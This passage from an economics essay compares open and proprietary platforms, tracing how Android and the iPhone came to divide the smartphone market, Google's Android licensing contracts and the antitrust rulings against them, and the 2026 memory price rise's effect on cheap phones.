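They then let the two kinds of platform compete, each with one application of its own that users need along with the platform. Suppose each system would attract 100 users if everything were free, switching costs nothing and, for simplicity, a price change in one system has no effect on the other. If different companies sell the proprietary platform and its application, both add a profit margin, and their system gets 33 users. In the open system only one seller adds a margin, so it gets 50. If a single company sells both the proprietary platform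 and its application, it considers that a high price for one reduces sales of the other, and its system also gets 50 users. The proprietary system then gets more users than the open one if switching to the open system costs anything or if the proprietary system starts with higher demand.

Economides and Katsamakas conclude that the proprietary system is likely to dominate in both users and profit, and they use this to explain Microsoft's position. Microsoft sold both Windows and its own Office applications, and demand for Windows was greater because more applications ran on it. But the conclusion depends heavily on that greater demand. When the two systems start with equal demand and separate companies sell the proprietary platform and its applications, the open platform has more users unless switching to it is expensive.

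The model of the contest also takes each system's starting demand as given. The finding about variety comes from a separate comparison of an industry with only an open platform and one with only a proprietary platform. The model therefore cannot show whether an open platform's wider choice of applications would eventually overcome its rival's head start. A system can also "dominate" without the market tipping. In the examples here, the smaller system keeps its users, and the maker of its application still earns a profit.

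### Opening part of a product and investing in a rival

A company can open part of its product and keep the rest closed. In *Mixed Source*, Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes (2009) study a company whose software consists of a base program that works alone and extensions that need a base. Opening either part lets outsiders improve it, but also lets anyone use it for free. When a free alternative exists, the company's profit per potential buyer is a quarter of the quality gap between its product and the free one, as in the earlier worked example with no running costs.

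Suppose a product's quality is the quality of its base multiplied by the quality of its extensions. The company's base has a quality of 2 and its extensions 3, so its product has a quality of 6. A free rival has a base of 1 and extensions of 2, so its quality is 2 and the gap is 4. If the company opens its extensions, users can combine them with the free base to get a product of quality 3. The gap narrows to 3, and outside contributors would have to make the extensions a third better to bring it back to 4. If the company opened its base instead, the free product would reach a quality of 4. The gap would narrow to 2, and contributors would have to double the quality of the base to bring it back to 4.

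The company in this example does better to open its extensions, where the free rival is already closest to matching it, though it may prefer to open nothing. Without a free rival, opening the extensions would be harmless, because nobody could use them without buying the base. Competition from an open product can therefore make a company more closed. In the published version of the paper, Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes (2011) add that the decision depends on compatibility. A company with high-quality software opens more of it when the free rival's parts are incompatible with its own, while a company with low-quality software opens more when the parts are compatible.

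Their 2009 paper also describes a model by Llanes and de Elejalde in which every company starts out the same and decides whether to be open or proprietary. In this model, both kinds can survive, with a few large proprietary companies alongside many small open ones.

Keeping a platform competitive takes continued investment. In *Investment Incentives in Open-Source and Proprietary Two-Sided Platforms*, Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes compare a proprietary platform, whose owner pays for improvements, with an open one that application developers improve. When both platforms have the same number of users and developers, the proprietary one gets more investment. Its owner can raise prices by the full amount an improvement is worth to users, whereas a developer gains only what the improvement adds to the price of its own application.

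An open platform can still attract more investment if its free access brings in more users. In one example from Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, the open platform gets more investment than the proprietary one when extra applications add a lot of value, and less when they add little. If users soon have enough software, the market may therefore be less likely to tip to a single platform, but the open platform may also attract less investment. *Linux vs. Windows*, a related paper, finds that reputation and the number of developers also affect which system gets more investment.

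When developers write for both platforms, the proprietary owner can benefit from a better open rival. Improvements to the open platform let developers earn more there, so they write more applications, which they also release on the proprietary platform. The same improvements draw some users away, so the owner gains only if the extra applications are worth more to it than the users it loses. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes use this argument to explain why Microsoft contributed to Linux, and cite a 2012 report that ranked the company seventeenth among contributors.

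Other companies may use an open product without paying for much of its development. August, Chen and Zhu (2020) point out in *Competition Among Proprietary and Open-Source Software Firms* that outside firms can both contribute to open-source software and compete to sell services for it, and that the licence is likely to affect their incentives.

### Conditions to check in real markets

For two platforms to coexist, something has to keep a small lead from growing. Any one of these conditions can be enough if it is strong:

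- Many users of each platform would stay with it even if the other became somewhat cheaper or gained more software.
- Developers release their most important products on both platforms, at about the same time and with similar quality.
- The smaller platform already has most of the software that its users want.

Both tiers also need money for new versions, which requires all of the following:

- The paid platform's revenue covers its running costs and its next version, even after any price cuts it needs to keep its users.
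- The open platform's sponsor or contributors earn enough from related products to keep improving it, even though competitors can use the improvements.
- Neither platform loses so many buyers to government mandates or other fixed commitments that it can no longer keep up in quality.

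## How did Android and the iPhone come to divide the smartphone market?

Smartphones now meet all three conditions that can keep a small lead from growing. Most users stay with the system they have, the leading developers write for both Android and the iPhone, and neither lacks important apps. But the three older platforms that made up most smartphone sales when Apple launched the iPhone in June 2007 all failed.

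### Five systems become two

In 2007 most smartphones ran Symbian, the operating system of Nokia, then the world's largest phone maker. Other manufacturers could license Symbian or Microsoft's Windows Mobile. The Canadian company Research in Motion (RIM) made both the BlackBerry phone and its software, mainly for businesses. Apple also controlled both the iPhone and its operating system, iOS. Google's Android, which any manufacturer could use, arrived 16 months after the iPhone, according to *Heterogeneous Applications and Platform Competition* (Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin, 2020).

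The table shows each system's share of worldwide smartphone sales. The figures up to 2013 are from the market research firm Gartner, and those for 2018 are from *Estimating Consumer Inertia in Repeated Choices of Smartphones* (Grzybowski and Nicolle, 2021).

| System | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian | 64% | 38% | under 1% | negligible |
| Windows Mobile, later Windows Phone | 12% | 4% | 3% | negligible |
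| BlackBerry | 10% | 16% | 2% | negligible |
| iPhone | 3% | 16% | 16% | 15% |
| Android | none | 23% | 78% | 85% |

Android took most of its share from the older systems, while the iPhone's share hardly changed after 2010. BlackBerry had a larger share in 2010 than in 2007, so a few years of good sales would have been poor evidence that BlackBerry could last.

The business model alone does not explain which systems survived. Like Android, Symbian and Windows were available to many manufacturers, and like the iPhone, BlackBerry was an expensive phone from a single company, but none of the three survived.

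In *Mobile Computing*, Bresnahan and Greenstein trace BlackBerry's fall partly to how its maker, RIM, ran the platform. A company that closely controls a platform can get developers to work toward a common goal, and RIM had done this very well for business software. The iPhone created a much larger market among consumers, who wanted different apps. RIM responded with new kinds of phone and an app store, and Bresnahan and Greenstein think it could have solved the technical problems. But its reputation and its developers were tied to business customers. By the time it changed course, it had too few users to attract consumer apps, and without enough of those apps it could not attract more users.

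Microsoft also failed, despite having far more money. It replaced Windows Mobile with a new system, Windows Phone, in 2010, and Nokia adopted it in place of Symbian the following year. Microsoft paid small bounties to developers who submitted an app, and reportedly offered up to $100,000 to a few selected developers. Bresnahan and colleagues write that the payments "did not draw developers' best work". Microsoft later bought Nokia's phone business, took a $7.6 billion charge on it and sold it.

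Microsoft, Samsung and Mozilla met the same obstacle. All three told Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), that they had failed to attract enough app developers, according to the CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Apple's Mobile Platform* (2025). Amazon's Fire Phone, which also had a limited choice of apps, lasted about a year in Britain. Amazon did better with tablets, perhaps because many people use them mainly for video and reading. Its version of Android ran on 10–30% of tablets in use in Britain from 2017 to 2024, so a third system is possible on some devices.

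Android succeeded as a late entrant partly because Google moved quickly by buying Android instead of starting from scratch. Bresnahan and Greenstein argue that a longer delay might have given Apple an unbeatable lead. Google also offered developers less restrictive terms. Apple approved every app, took a share of the revenue and allowed no other app store. Android developers could sell their apps anywhere, which got them to market sooner and gave them some assurance that Google would not exploit them later. But Google's looser control also let manufacturers change Android in different ways, and some of their versions were incompatible.

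### Why the US market did not tip

By early 2013, Android had 52% of US smartphone users and the iPhone had 39%. The market then stayed close to an even split for years, although Android's lead should have kept growing under standard tipping theory.

Bresnahan and colleagues explain the split by dropping the assumption that all apps are alike. A few "star" apps appeal to a large share of users, and many others appeal to very few. Suppose an app costs $100,000 to write for a platform and earns $1 from each person who uses it. On a platform with 50 million users, it breaks even if 0.2% of them use it. If the platform shrinks by a fifth, to 40 million users, that threshold rises to 0.25%. The platform loses only apps that fewer than one user in 400 wanted, so the remaining users hardly notice.

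On a platform with 5 million users, the same app needs 2% of them. If a fifth of those users leave, the threshold rises to 2.5%, and the platform loses apps that as many as one user in 40 wanted. More users then leave, which raises the threshold again. Only a large platform can therefore safely lose some users. In the standard theory, by contrast, a larger market is more likely to tip.

To test the idea, Bresnahan and colleagues used data from January 2013 on the apps that 5,000 American iPhone users and 5,000 American Android users had on their phones. They looked at apps that at least six people in either group used, excluding those made by Apple, Google, phone makers and mobile networks. Developers offered about two-thirds of the remaining 1,044 apps on both systems.

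They then estimated how the total appeal of a platform's apps would change if the platform gained or lost users. They had no direct measure of how strongly users respond to apps, so they calculated how strong the response would have to be for an evenly split market to become unstable.

| Market | Gain in the total appeal of apps from 10% more users | Loss of iPhone users, for each 1% loss in the appeal of its apps, that would make the market unstable |
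|---|---|---|
| United States, January 2013 | 0.2% | 25% |
| A market one-sixth as large | 1.7–1.8% | 3% |
| United States with a third platform one-eighth the size of the iPhone | 0.2% for the two leaders, 2.4% for the third | 3% |

The US figure is implausibly high, because the market would tip only if losing the eBay app alone drove more than a quarter of iPhone users to Android. The 3% threshold is much easier to reach, which fits the failure of Windows Phone and BlackBerry in the same country where the two leaders were stable.

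The explanation for why other platforms failed is less certain than the one for why Android and the iPhone survived. Bresnahan and colleagues had no data on Windows or BlackBerry apps, so they assumed a hypothetical third platform with the same costs and app appeal as the iPhone. The third platform was still fragile, even though this assumption favored Microsoft.

The calculation for a smaller market also assumes that market is self-contained, but a developer who has written an iPhone app for Americans can offer it in Denmark at little extra cost. This may be why the less popular system can survive in countries where most smartphone users choose the other. Bresnahan and colleagues report that about two-thirds of smartphones in Japan and Denmark were iPhones, compared with under 30% in Germany and France. Apple needs enough buyers worldwide to pay for the next version of iOS, but not a large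 share in every country.

### How much depends on developers writing for both systems

Bresnahan and colleagues estimate from 2013 data that a developer's profit per user, relative to the cost of writing the app, was three-quarters as high on Android as on the iPhone. Android had about a third more users, which almost exactly made up the difference. An app paid for itself on either system if the developer could expect about 0.1% of that system's users to adopt it. The iPhone thus kept its developers despite having fewer users, because each user was worth more to them.

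*Platform Choice by Mobile App Developers* (Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin, 2014), an earlier version of the research, concluded that tipping was unlikely because the makers of the most popular apps had strong incentives to write for both systems. In the 2020 paper's model, however, two platforms with entirely separate sets of star apps would be just as stable, provided the apps were equally appealing. The market doesn't tip because the best apps remain profitable on a platform that has lost some of its users. In smartphones, this meant that developers wrote those apps for both systems.

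More recently, 54 of 55 app developers that gave evidence to the CMA offered their apps on both systems. Nearly all of those it asked about timing tried to release new apps and updates on both at once. When they didn't, it was usually because of testing or practical constraints. Apple reported that 24 of the 25 most popular free iPhone apps in February 2025 were also available from Google's app store.

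Android and the iPhone have so many apps in common that apps give people little reason to switch between them. Only 14% of the people in the CMA's survey who had switched mentioned a better choice of apps as a reason, and 2% called it the most important one. These people were choosing between two systems that already had nearly all the popular apps, so their answers are little help in predicting what would happen to a new platform without them.

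### Why so few people switch

Grzybowski and Nicolle studied 9,799 customers of one European mobile operator who changed phones between July 2011 and December 2014. All were on plans without a phone subsidy, so the operator's discounts did not influence their choice. Among iPhone owners, 66% chose another iPhone, while 57% of Android owners, 18% of Windows owners and 14% of BlackBerry owners stayed with the same operating system.

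Some people buy another iPhone because they would choose one even if they had never owned one. Others would now prefer Android but don't want the trouble of moving their data and learning a new system. Grzybowski and Nicolle used each customer's series of choices to separate lasting preferences from the difficulty of switching. They found evidence of both, and found that leaving the iPhone was harder than leaving Android.

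They then simulated the market without switching costs and found that the iPhone lost share to Android and the smaller systems. They conclude that Apple kept its position because of switching costs. This makes coexistence look more fragile than the app data suggested. If they are right, a tool that made switching easy could have weakened Apple even though developers were writing for both systems.

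This result is hard to generalize because the sample comes from one operator in one country and contains an unusually large share of iPhone users. The study also cannot separate attachment to the operating system from attachment to the brand, because only Apple sells phones with iOS.

In another of their simulations, Samsung replaces Android with its own system. If buyers valued the new system as much as Android, Samsung's share of all phones would fall only from 34.2% to 31.7%, so switching costs alone would not have stopped Samsung. But equal value would be hard to achieve because a new system starts without the apps that make Android useful, which is the problem Samsung described to the CMA.

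The CMA asked 2,851 British smartphone users what they had done when they last replaced their phone. The results, published in 2025, showed even less switching.

| Previous phone | Changed system | Considered changing but stayed | Did not consider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 4% | 11% | 85% |
| Android | 14% | 10% | 76% |

The newer rates are not directly comparable with the earlier study's rates from 2011 to 2014, because many people were then leaving BlackBerry, Windows and phones without apps. But the newer rates leave little doubt that each system now has many users who would stay despite a modest change in price or quality.

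The CMA saw this as a sign of weak competition. A company has less reason to keep its prices down when 85% of its customers never look at the alternative. Apple objected that its buyers consider phones across a broad range of prices, citing survey data in which 38% of people who switched to the iPhone came from an Android phone costing less than £300. The CMA accepted that cheap Android phones restrain Apple, but thought the effect was limited. Two platforms can therefore coexist for years without competing hard for each other's customers.

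### Apple at the top, Android everywhere

Price separates the two systems more clearly than apps do. The CMA's figures for new phones in Britain in 2024 show how sales divided.

| Price of phone | Share of all sales | Android's share | iPhone's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £300 | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| £300 to £600 | 19% | 61% | 39% |
| Over £600 | 58% | 18% | 82% |

This resembles the pattern in the theory of vertical differentiation, where one seller serves the buyers who care most about quality and a cheaper rival serves the rest. Apple's customers told the CMA that they cared less about price than Android users did, and more about design, privacy and how well the phone worked with their other devices. But Android also has some premium buyers, since nearly a quarter of new Android phones cost more than £600.

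People who switch between Android and the iPhone often change price level too. Among people whose previous phone ran Android, 20% of those whose current phone cost over £600 had switched to the iPhone, compared with 6% of those whose phone cost £300 or less. Among people whose previous phone was an iPhone, 2% of those in the higher price band had switched to Android, compared with 14% in the lower one. This is partly because Apple sold no new iPhones for £300 or less, but the figures still suggest that Android's cheap phones mostly serve people Apple is not trying to reach.

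Britain is a rich country where the iPhone is unusually popular. Worldwide, a much larger proportion of Android users have cheap phones than in Britain, and Google's version of Android has had a share of 65% to 72% since 2016, according to the CMA.

### Units, revenue and profit

Apple sold 20% of the world's smartphones in 2025, according to preliminary figures from Counterpoint Research (2025). Samsung had 19% and Xiaomi 13%. Since only Apple's phones run iOS, Apple's share of units was also iOS's. Nearly all the other phones ran some form of Android. The exceptions included Huawei phones running the company's own system, HarmonyOS, which it adopted after US restrictions cut it off from Google's apps in 2019.

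Apple's share of revenue is much larger than its share of phones. TechInsights' *Value Share* (2026) reports that Apple received $57.0 billion, or 53%, of manufacturers' $107.5 billion in wholesale revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That was a record for Apple, in a quarter when the industry shipped 2.2% fewer phones than a year earlier and rising memory prices had begun to affect cheap models.

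Apple's revenue and unit shares cover different periods, so they give only a rough idea of the price gap. If Apple also had 20% of units in early 2026, when it collected more than half the revenue, its average wholesale price was about 4.5 times that of all other makers. If it had 25%, its record share from the last quarter of 2025, its price was about 3.4 times theirs.

Profit is harder to measure because Apple publishes its iPhone revenue but not its iPhone profit, and several rivals report phones together with other products. Analysts therefore estimate each maker's costs and subtract them from its phone revenue. Counterpoint estimated that Apple earned about 85% of the industry's operating profit in 2022, on 48% of revenue and 18% of units. These estimates depend heavily on how analysts divide shared costs like research and marketing. They can also exaggerate the leader's position, because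 losses at other companies shrink the industry total. In some quarters during the 2010s, estimates of Apple's share exceeded 100%.

These estimates leave out most of what Google earns from Android, because Google makes its money mainly from advertising and apps rather than phone sales. They show that Apple can easily pay for the next iPhone, but they don't show that Android is short of money.

### Why cheap phones did not sink the iPhone

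Many observers expected Android's growth to lead to Apple's decline. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, made the best-known argument for this view. In his theory of low-end disruption, an established company keeps improving its product for its most demanding customers until it offers more than most people need. A newcomer then sells a cheaper, worse product to the least demanding customers, whom the established company lets go because they bring in little profit. The newcomer improves its product and gradually wins over more demanding customers. Christensen's standard example was the small American steel mills that melted scrap, which began with reinforcing bars for concrete, the least profitable kind of steel, and gradually moved up to sheet steel.

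Christensen linked this to how companies build their products. While a product is not yet good enough, a company that designs all the parts together has an advantage because it can adjust each part to suit the others. Once the product is more than good enough, specialists can make the parts separately and compete on price. Personal computers developed this way, and smartphones seemed to be following the same pattern, with Apple designing everything in the iPhone itself and dozens of manufacturers sharing Google's Android system.

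Clayton Christensen's first forecast about the iPhone rested on a different part of his disruption theory than his later warning about cheap, modular phones. In 2007 he told *BusinessWeek* that Apple was unlikely to succeed, because the iPhone was a better version of an existing product and the established phone makers had every reason to fight back. He later said he had missed that the iPhone was disrupting the laptop. In a 2013 interview with *Wired*, he worried that Android would do to Apple what modular products had done to integrated ones in other industries.

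Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, replied that year in *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*. He argued that the theory drew mainly on products that businesses buy. A corporate buyer usually chooses for other people and compares products on features that are easy to list, such as price, speed and storage. Once a cheap product meets the requirements, paying more is hard to justify. People who buy a phone for themselves also care about how it looks and how pleasant it is to use. Thompson thought that a company designing hardware and software together would keep an advantage in these qualities, and that a product could never be too easy to use.

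Christensen expected the iPhone's quality advantage to lose its value to buyers as cheap phones improved, while Thompson expected it to keep much of that value. The sales figures so far support Thompson. Apple's share of units was 16% in 2013 and 20% in 2025, although Android phones became better and cheaper over that period. In Britain, Android users were more than three times as likely to move to the iPhone as iPhone users were to move to Android. Phones that sell for $1,000 or more brought in over a third of the industry's wholesale revenue in early 2026, nearly double the amount of a year earlier. That would be surprising if phones had long been better than buyers needed.

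But sales figures cannot show why people stayed with Apple. Switching costs would also have kept them there, even if they had stopped noticing any difference in quality. Switching costs cannot explain why Android users moved to the iPhone, however, because those users had to bear them. Easier credit may also have helped Apple. Counterpoint Research says financing options encouraged people to buy premium phones in 2025.

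Christensen's theory better explains the companies that disappeared. Android, which any manufacturer could use, overwhelmed Symbian and spread from cheap phones to expensive ones. Thompson accepted much of Christensen's account for goods that businesses buy, and made an exception only for products whose buyers are also their users. BlackBerry fits this distinction more closely. RIM had built its phones for corporate technology departments, and it lost its lead when ordinary people began choosing smartphones for themselves.

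## Who pays for Android, and how open is it?

Google charges manufacturers nothing for Android's basic code, but it has paid for its development since 2005, when it bought the company that started Android. Google makes most of its money from search advertising. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) recounts that Google expected searches to move from computers to phones. If other companies controlled the software on those phones, they could send the searches to a rival.

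### A free layer and a licensed one

Google publishes the source code of new versions of Android through the Android Open Source Project. Anyone can download this code, change it and sell phones that run the modified version, which developers call a fork. The code covers a phone's basic functions but leaves out Google's own products, such as the Play Store, Google Search and the Chrome browser, which manufacturers need a licence from Google to install.

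The licensed layer also contains functions that other companies' apps rely on. A taxi app might use Google's code to show a map and to alert the passenger when the car arrives. On a phone without the licensed layer, those features fail until the developer replaces Google's functions with someone else's. Making these replacements was costly, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026), which reviews the European case against Google. The technical gap between Google's proprietary functions and the open code widened from 2011 to 2018.

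The Play Store is even harder to do without. The European Commission found that it supplied more than 90% of apps downloaded on Android devices, and manufacturers said buyers expected it on a new phone. Buyers could not lawfully add it themselves. A manufacturer that used only the free layer would therefore sell phones without the main source of apps, and some apps that buyers found elsewhere would not work properly.

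China is different because the Play Store is not available there. Manufacturers run their own app stores, and developers write apps that don't need Google's functions. A phone without the licensed layer is at no disadvantage there, because its competitors lack it too.

### How Google gets its money back

Google does not publish Android's costs or profits. The best-known estimate comes from Oracle, which was suing Google over Android's use of Java software. In January 2016 Oracle's lawyer told a US court that Android had brought in $31 billion of revenue and $22 billion of profit since its launch in 2008. Google objected that the information was confidential and said it did not allocate revenue or profit to Android separately. The figures are only a rough guide, because Google's opponent chose what to count.

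Some of the money comes from the Play Store's commission on apps and digital purchases. A court filing by a group of US states, made public in 2021, put the store's 2019 revenue at $11.2 billion and its operating profit at $7 billion. Google said the states were using the numbers to misrepresent its business.

Android also brings people to Google's search engine, because few of them change the one that comes with their phone. In 2016, people with Android devices, which came with Google Search and Chrome, made more than 95% of their searches on Google. On Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing, the figure was less than 25%. The European Commission used this comparison to show how much preinstallation matters. The comparison probably overstates the effect, since people who bought Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than most people did. But that preference alone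 is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points.

Google pays for the same advantage on the iPhone. In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. According to his ruling, Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion for 2022. An economist for Google had testified that Apple received 36% of the advertising revenue from searches in its Safari browser. If that rate applied to the whole payment, the searches brought in about $56 billion, and Google kept about $36 billion before its own costs.

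Google therefore earns money from both phone platforms. The European Commission noted that an Android user who switched to an iPhone would probably keep using Google Search, so the switch would do little harm to Google's main business. Apple benefits too, since Google's payment equalled 17.5% of Apple's operating profit in 2020, when it was a little over half as large as in 2022. In the economic models of a free product and a premium one, each buyer that one side wins is a loss to the other. Google and Apple have much less reason to try to drive the other out of the market, because Google makes money whichever phone people choose.

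### What manufacturers had to sign

Before the European Commission's 2018 decision, Google did not charge for the licensed layer, but manufacturers had to accept conditions to get it. The table shows the three kinds of contract in the European case.

| Contract | What the manufacturer received | What it had to do | Final result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution agreement | The Play Store and Google's other apps | Install Google Search and Chrome | Illegal |
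| Anti-fragmentation agreement | The right to sign a distribution agreement | Sell no device with a version of Android that Google had not approved | Illegal for devices without Google's apps |
| Revenue-share agreement for a range of devices | A share of Google's advertising revenue | Install no rival search service on any device in the range | Finding of illegality annulled |

The anti-fragmentation agreement was powerful because it covered everything a manufacturer sold. A company with 20 Android models that tried a fork on one would risk losing the Play Store on the other 19, so even a promising fork would rarely be worth it.

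The revenue-share agreements worked similarly against rival search engines. Suppose Google paid a manufacturer $5 for each of 10 million phones, provided that none of them came with a competing search app. A rival that wanted to be on 1 million of those phones would have to replace the whole $50 million, which is $50 for each phone it was on. Google ended this type of agreement in March 2014 and instead paid for exclusivity on each device separately. Between 2011 and 2016, the two types of agreement together covered more than half of the Google Android devices sold in the European Economic Area.

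The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in July 2018 and gave it 90 days to end these practices. Google appealed to the EU's General Court, which upheld most of the decision in September 2022 but annulled the part about revenue sharing across a range of devices. The court found errors in the Commission's test of whether an equally efficient rival could have matched the payments, and ruled that the Commission had denied Google a proper hearing on that evidence. It lowered the fine to €4.125 billion.

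Google appealed again and lost. On 2 July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the reduced fine, according to its press release, *Google Android* (2026). No further appeal is possible. Google responded that Android offers choice, as Horne reported in *Google loses final fight over $4.7 billion Android antitrust fine* (2026).

### Did free Android depend on the restrictions?

Google argued that it could give Android away only because the contracts guaranteed a place for the apps that earned money. The European Commission replied that Google took billions of dollars a year from the Play Store alone, collected valuable data from Android devices, and would still have earned a great deal from search advertising without the restrictions. The General Court held that Google had not proved it needed the restrictions to recover its costs.

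In October 2018, Google changed its terms in Europe to let manufacturers sell forks alongside phones with Google's apps. It also began charging for a licence to the Play Store and related apps, up to $40 per device according to press reports, and offered separate free licences for Search and Chrome. Android remained Europe's most common phone system, which suggests that the old terms were not essential there. This only partly tests Google's argument, because Google could still pay manufacturers to install Search and Chrome, and it kept the old terms in most other countries.

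India's competition authority reached similar conclusions in October 2022 and fined Google 13.4 billion rupees, about $162 million. Google responded in January 2023 by letting manufacturers in India license its apps individually and sell devices that run forks of Android. That March, an appeal tribunal upheld the fine but struck out four of the authority's ten orders, including one that would have stopped Google from denying rivals access to its proprietary functions. Google and the authority both appealed to India's Supreme Court.

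American courts have also restricted the contracts. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's remedies ruling in the search case, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), bars Google from making a Play Store licence conditional on installing Search, Chrome or its Gemini AI app. Google can still pay for placement, but not for exclusivity. Judge Mehta thought that banning payments would do substantial, in some cases crippling, harm to the companies that receive them. He also refused to include a possible forced sale of Android in the judgment. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

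### The argument about fragmentation

Google's other main defence was that Android needed protection from fragmentation, the spread of versions that cannot run the same apps. The earlier example of a $100,000 app, which broke even with 0.2% of a platform's 50 million users, shows the possible danger. If the platform split into ten incompatible versions of equal size and the developer had to rewrite the app for each, the app would need 2% of each version's users to break even. Many apps would not be worth writing. Adapting an app usually costs much less than rewriting it, so the real damage would be smaller, but developers would still have to spend money on each version.

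Google told the European courts that fragmentation could threaten Android's survival. It also said that faulty forks would damage its reputation, and that without the agreements other companies could profit from its technology while contributing nothing.

The European Commission accepted that Google could set technical standards for phones that carried Google's apps, but it objected to the rule that a manufacturer of such phones could not sell even one device with an incompatible fork of Android. It thought Google could have kept its own version consistent without that rule, and had given no credible evidence that forks would fail technically or be unable to run apps.

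The General Court agreed. It suggested that Google could protect its reputation by reserving the names "Google" and "Android" for approved devices. It also said that when Google chose to publish the code, it accepted that companies could use the technology without paying.

The courts did not decide whether fragmentation would have been good or bad for the industry. The General Court thought this unnecessary because Android was already so much stronger than any fork. Google also argued that manufacturers would have avoided forks even without the agreements, because they wanted Google's proprietary functions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the European Commission did not have to work out what would have happened without the agreements, since it had enough other evidence that they restricted competition. The rulings settled the legal case, but not whether a fork could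 have become a lasting third platform.

### What happened to phones without Google's layer

Amazon made the most determined attempt outside China to establish a fork of Android. It built Fire OS with its own app store and wanted other manufacturers to use the system. Six of the largest refused, telling Amazon that this would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Google blamed Fire OS's failure on other causes, including the lack of the Play Store. The General Court accepted that there might have been other causes, but noted that Google's commercial policy had contributed to those causes.

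Google's contracts kept Fire OS off other companies' devices, but removing them would probably not have been enough to make a phone without Google's layer popular. No agreement with Google stopped Amazon from selling its own Fire Phone, but the phone was short-lived. It was expensive for a first attempt and also had few apps. In 2025 Amazon began to move away from Android with a television stick that runs Vega, its own Linux-based system.

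The Nokia X had even less time. Nokia launched this cheap phone, with Microsoft's services in place of Google's, in February 2014, while waiting to complete the sale of its phone business to Microsoft. The sale went through in April, and in July Microsoft announced that future models would run Windows. Microsoft had its own phone system to promote, so the cancellation is poor evidence about what buyers wanted.

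In May 2019, the US government restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei, which prevented Google from licensing its apps for new Huawei models. Huawei could still use Android's open-source code, which anyone can download without Google's permission. In September 2019, it launched the Mate 30, an expensive Android phone without Google's apps. It also built its own app store and replacements for Google's functions, and offered developers $1 billion in incentives.

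Huawei's sales then rose in China and fell abroad. We would expect this because Google's layer is more valuable abroad than in China, although many Chinese buyers also chose Huawei out of patriotism. Later figures are harder to interpret because US rules also cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips from 2020, and its sales collapsed in China too.

Huawei left Android in stages. Its first HarmonyOS phones, in 2021, contained Android code and could run Android apps, so Huawei avoided the usual shortage of apps on a new platform. Counterpoint Research estimated that HarmonyOS ran on 17% of smartphones sold in China in early 2024, just ahead of the iPhone's 16%. In October 2024 Huawei released a version without the Android code or support for Android apps, and said that more than 15,000 apps and services were ready for it.

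HarmonyOS shows that a company can use an open platform to build a separate one. Few others could do the same. Huawei was one of the world's largest phone makers, could spend heavily for years, and had a huge home market where no competitor offered the Play Store.

### Tighter control since 2025

Google has always written much of Android in private, but it used to develop some parts, such as the Bluetooth software, in public, where outsiders could watch and contribute. At the end of March 2025 it moved this work to private branches, copies of the code that only Google and its licensed partners can see. It still publishes the code of finished versions, but in January 2026 it said it would do so twice a year, in the second and fourth quarters, instead of every quarter. Companies that build forks can use the same code as before, but they get some of it later and have less warning of changes.

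Google has also begun verifying the identity of Android developers. Since 30 September 2026, certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have accepted apps from participating stores only if Google has verified the developer, as Keverenge reported in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (2026). Certified devices have passed Google's compatibility tests and can carry its apps, so the rule does not affect forks without the licensed layer.

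The rest of the world will follow in January 2027, according to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026). The checks will eventually cover apps from every source, including direct downloads from websites (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

Google says the checks protect against fraud and malware. When it announced them in August 2025, it said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the open internet than in the Play Store. The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers must pay Google a fee, show government identification and list all their apps before they can share even one with friends. It also says people will permanently lose the ability to run whatever software they choose.

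This last claim goes too far, because people can still install apps from unverified developers through what Google calls an "advanced flow", extra steps that include a 24-hour wait. Android will still give its users more freedom than the iPhone does. But developers who rely on people outside the official stores will lose some of them to the delay, and Google sets its length. Android's early promise that developers could sell their apps anywhere was one reason they trusted Google not to exploit them later, and that promise is now weaker.

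Android is the only phone operating system with an open-source base that has lasted worldwide. Throughout, it has had a rich sponsor that centrally controlled the apps and functions manufacturers most needed.

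## What happened to cheap phones when memory prices rose in 2026?

Google gives away Android's basic code, but phone makers still have to buy parts, and a cheap phone sells for little more than its parts cost. In 2026, memory became several times more expensive. Cheap and expensive phones both need it, so the shortage tested how well the low end of a market survives when an input it shares with the high end becomes scarce.

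Phones use two kinds of memory, DRAM for running apps and NAND flash for storing apps and photographs. AI data centres need huge amounts of both. After years of investing too little in new capacity, memory makers moved production to the more profitable chips that AI companies wanted, according to ICTbusiness' *Memory Costs Will Reduce PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026*. By December 2026, AI orders and long-term supply agreements took up about half of the available capacity, according to the market research firm IDC, cited in Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*.

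### Why the shortage hurt cheap phones most

In the second quarter of 2026, memory cost nearly 300% more than a year earlier and made up over 65% of the component cost of low-end phones, according to IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026). If such a phone's components now cost $100, memory is $65 of that. A year earlier, the same memory would have cost about $16 and all the components $51, so the total has roughly doubled. If memory had made up 10% of a premium phone's component cost, the same rise would add about 30% to that cost.

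The table adds invented prices for both phones, to show how much money each maker has left if it does not charge more.

| | Low-end phone, before | Low-end phone, after | Premium phone, before | Premium phone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $16 | $65 | $50 | $200 |
| Other components | $35 | $35 | $450 | $450 |
| All components | $51 | $100 | $500 | $650 |
| Maker's selling price | $60 | $60 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
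| Left after components | $9 | –$40 | $500 | $350 |

The maker of the low-end phone would have to raise its price by two-thirds just to cover the cost of parts. The maker of the premium phone pays $150 more for memory, three times the increase on the low-end phone, but could still make a profit without raising its price. Real manufacturers reduced the impact by repackaging older models and returning to 4G versions.

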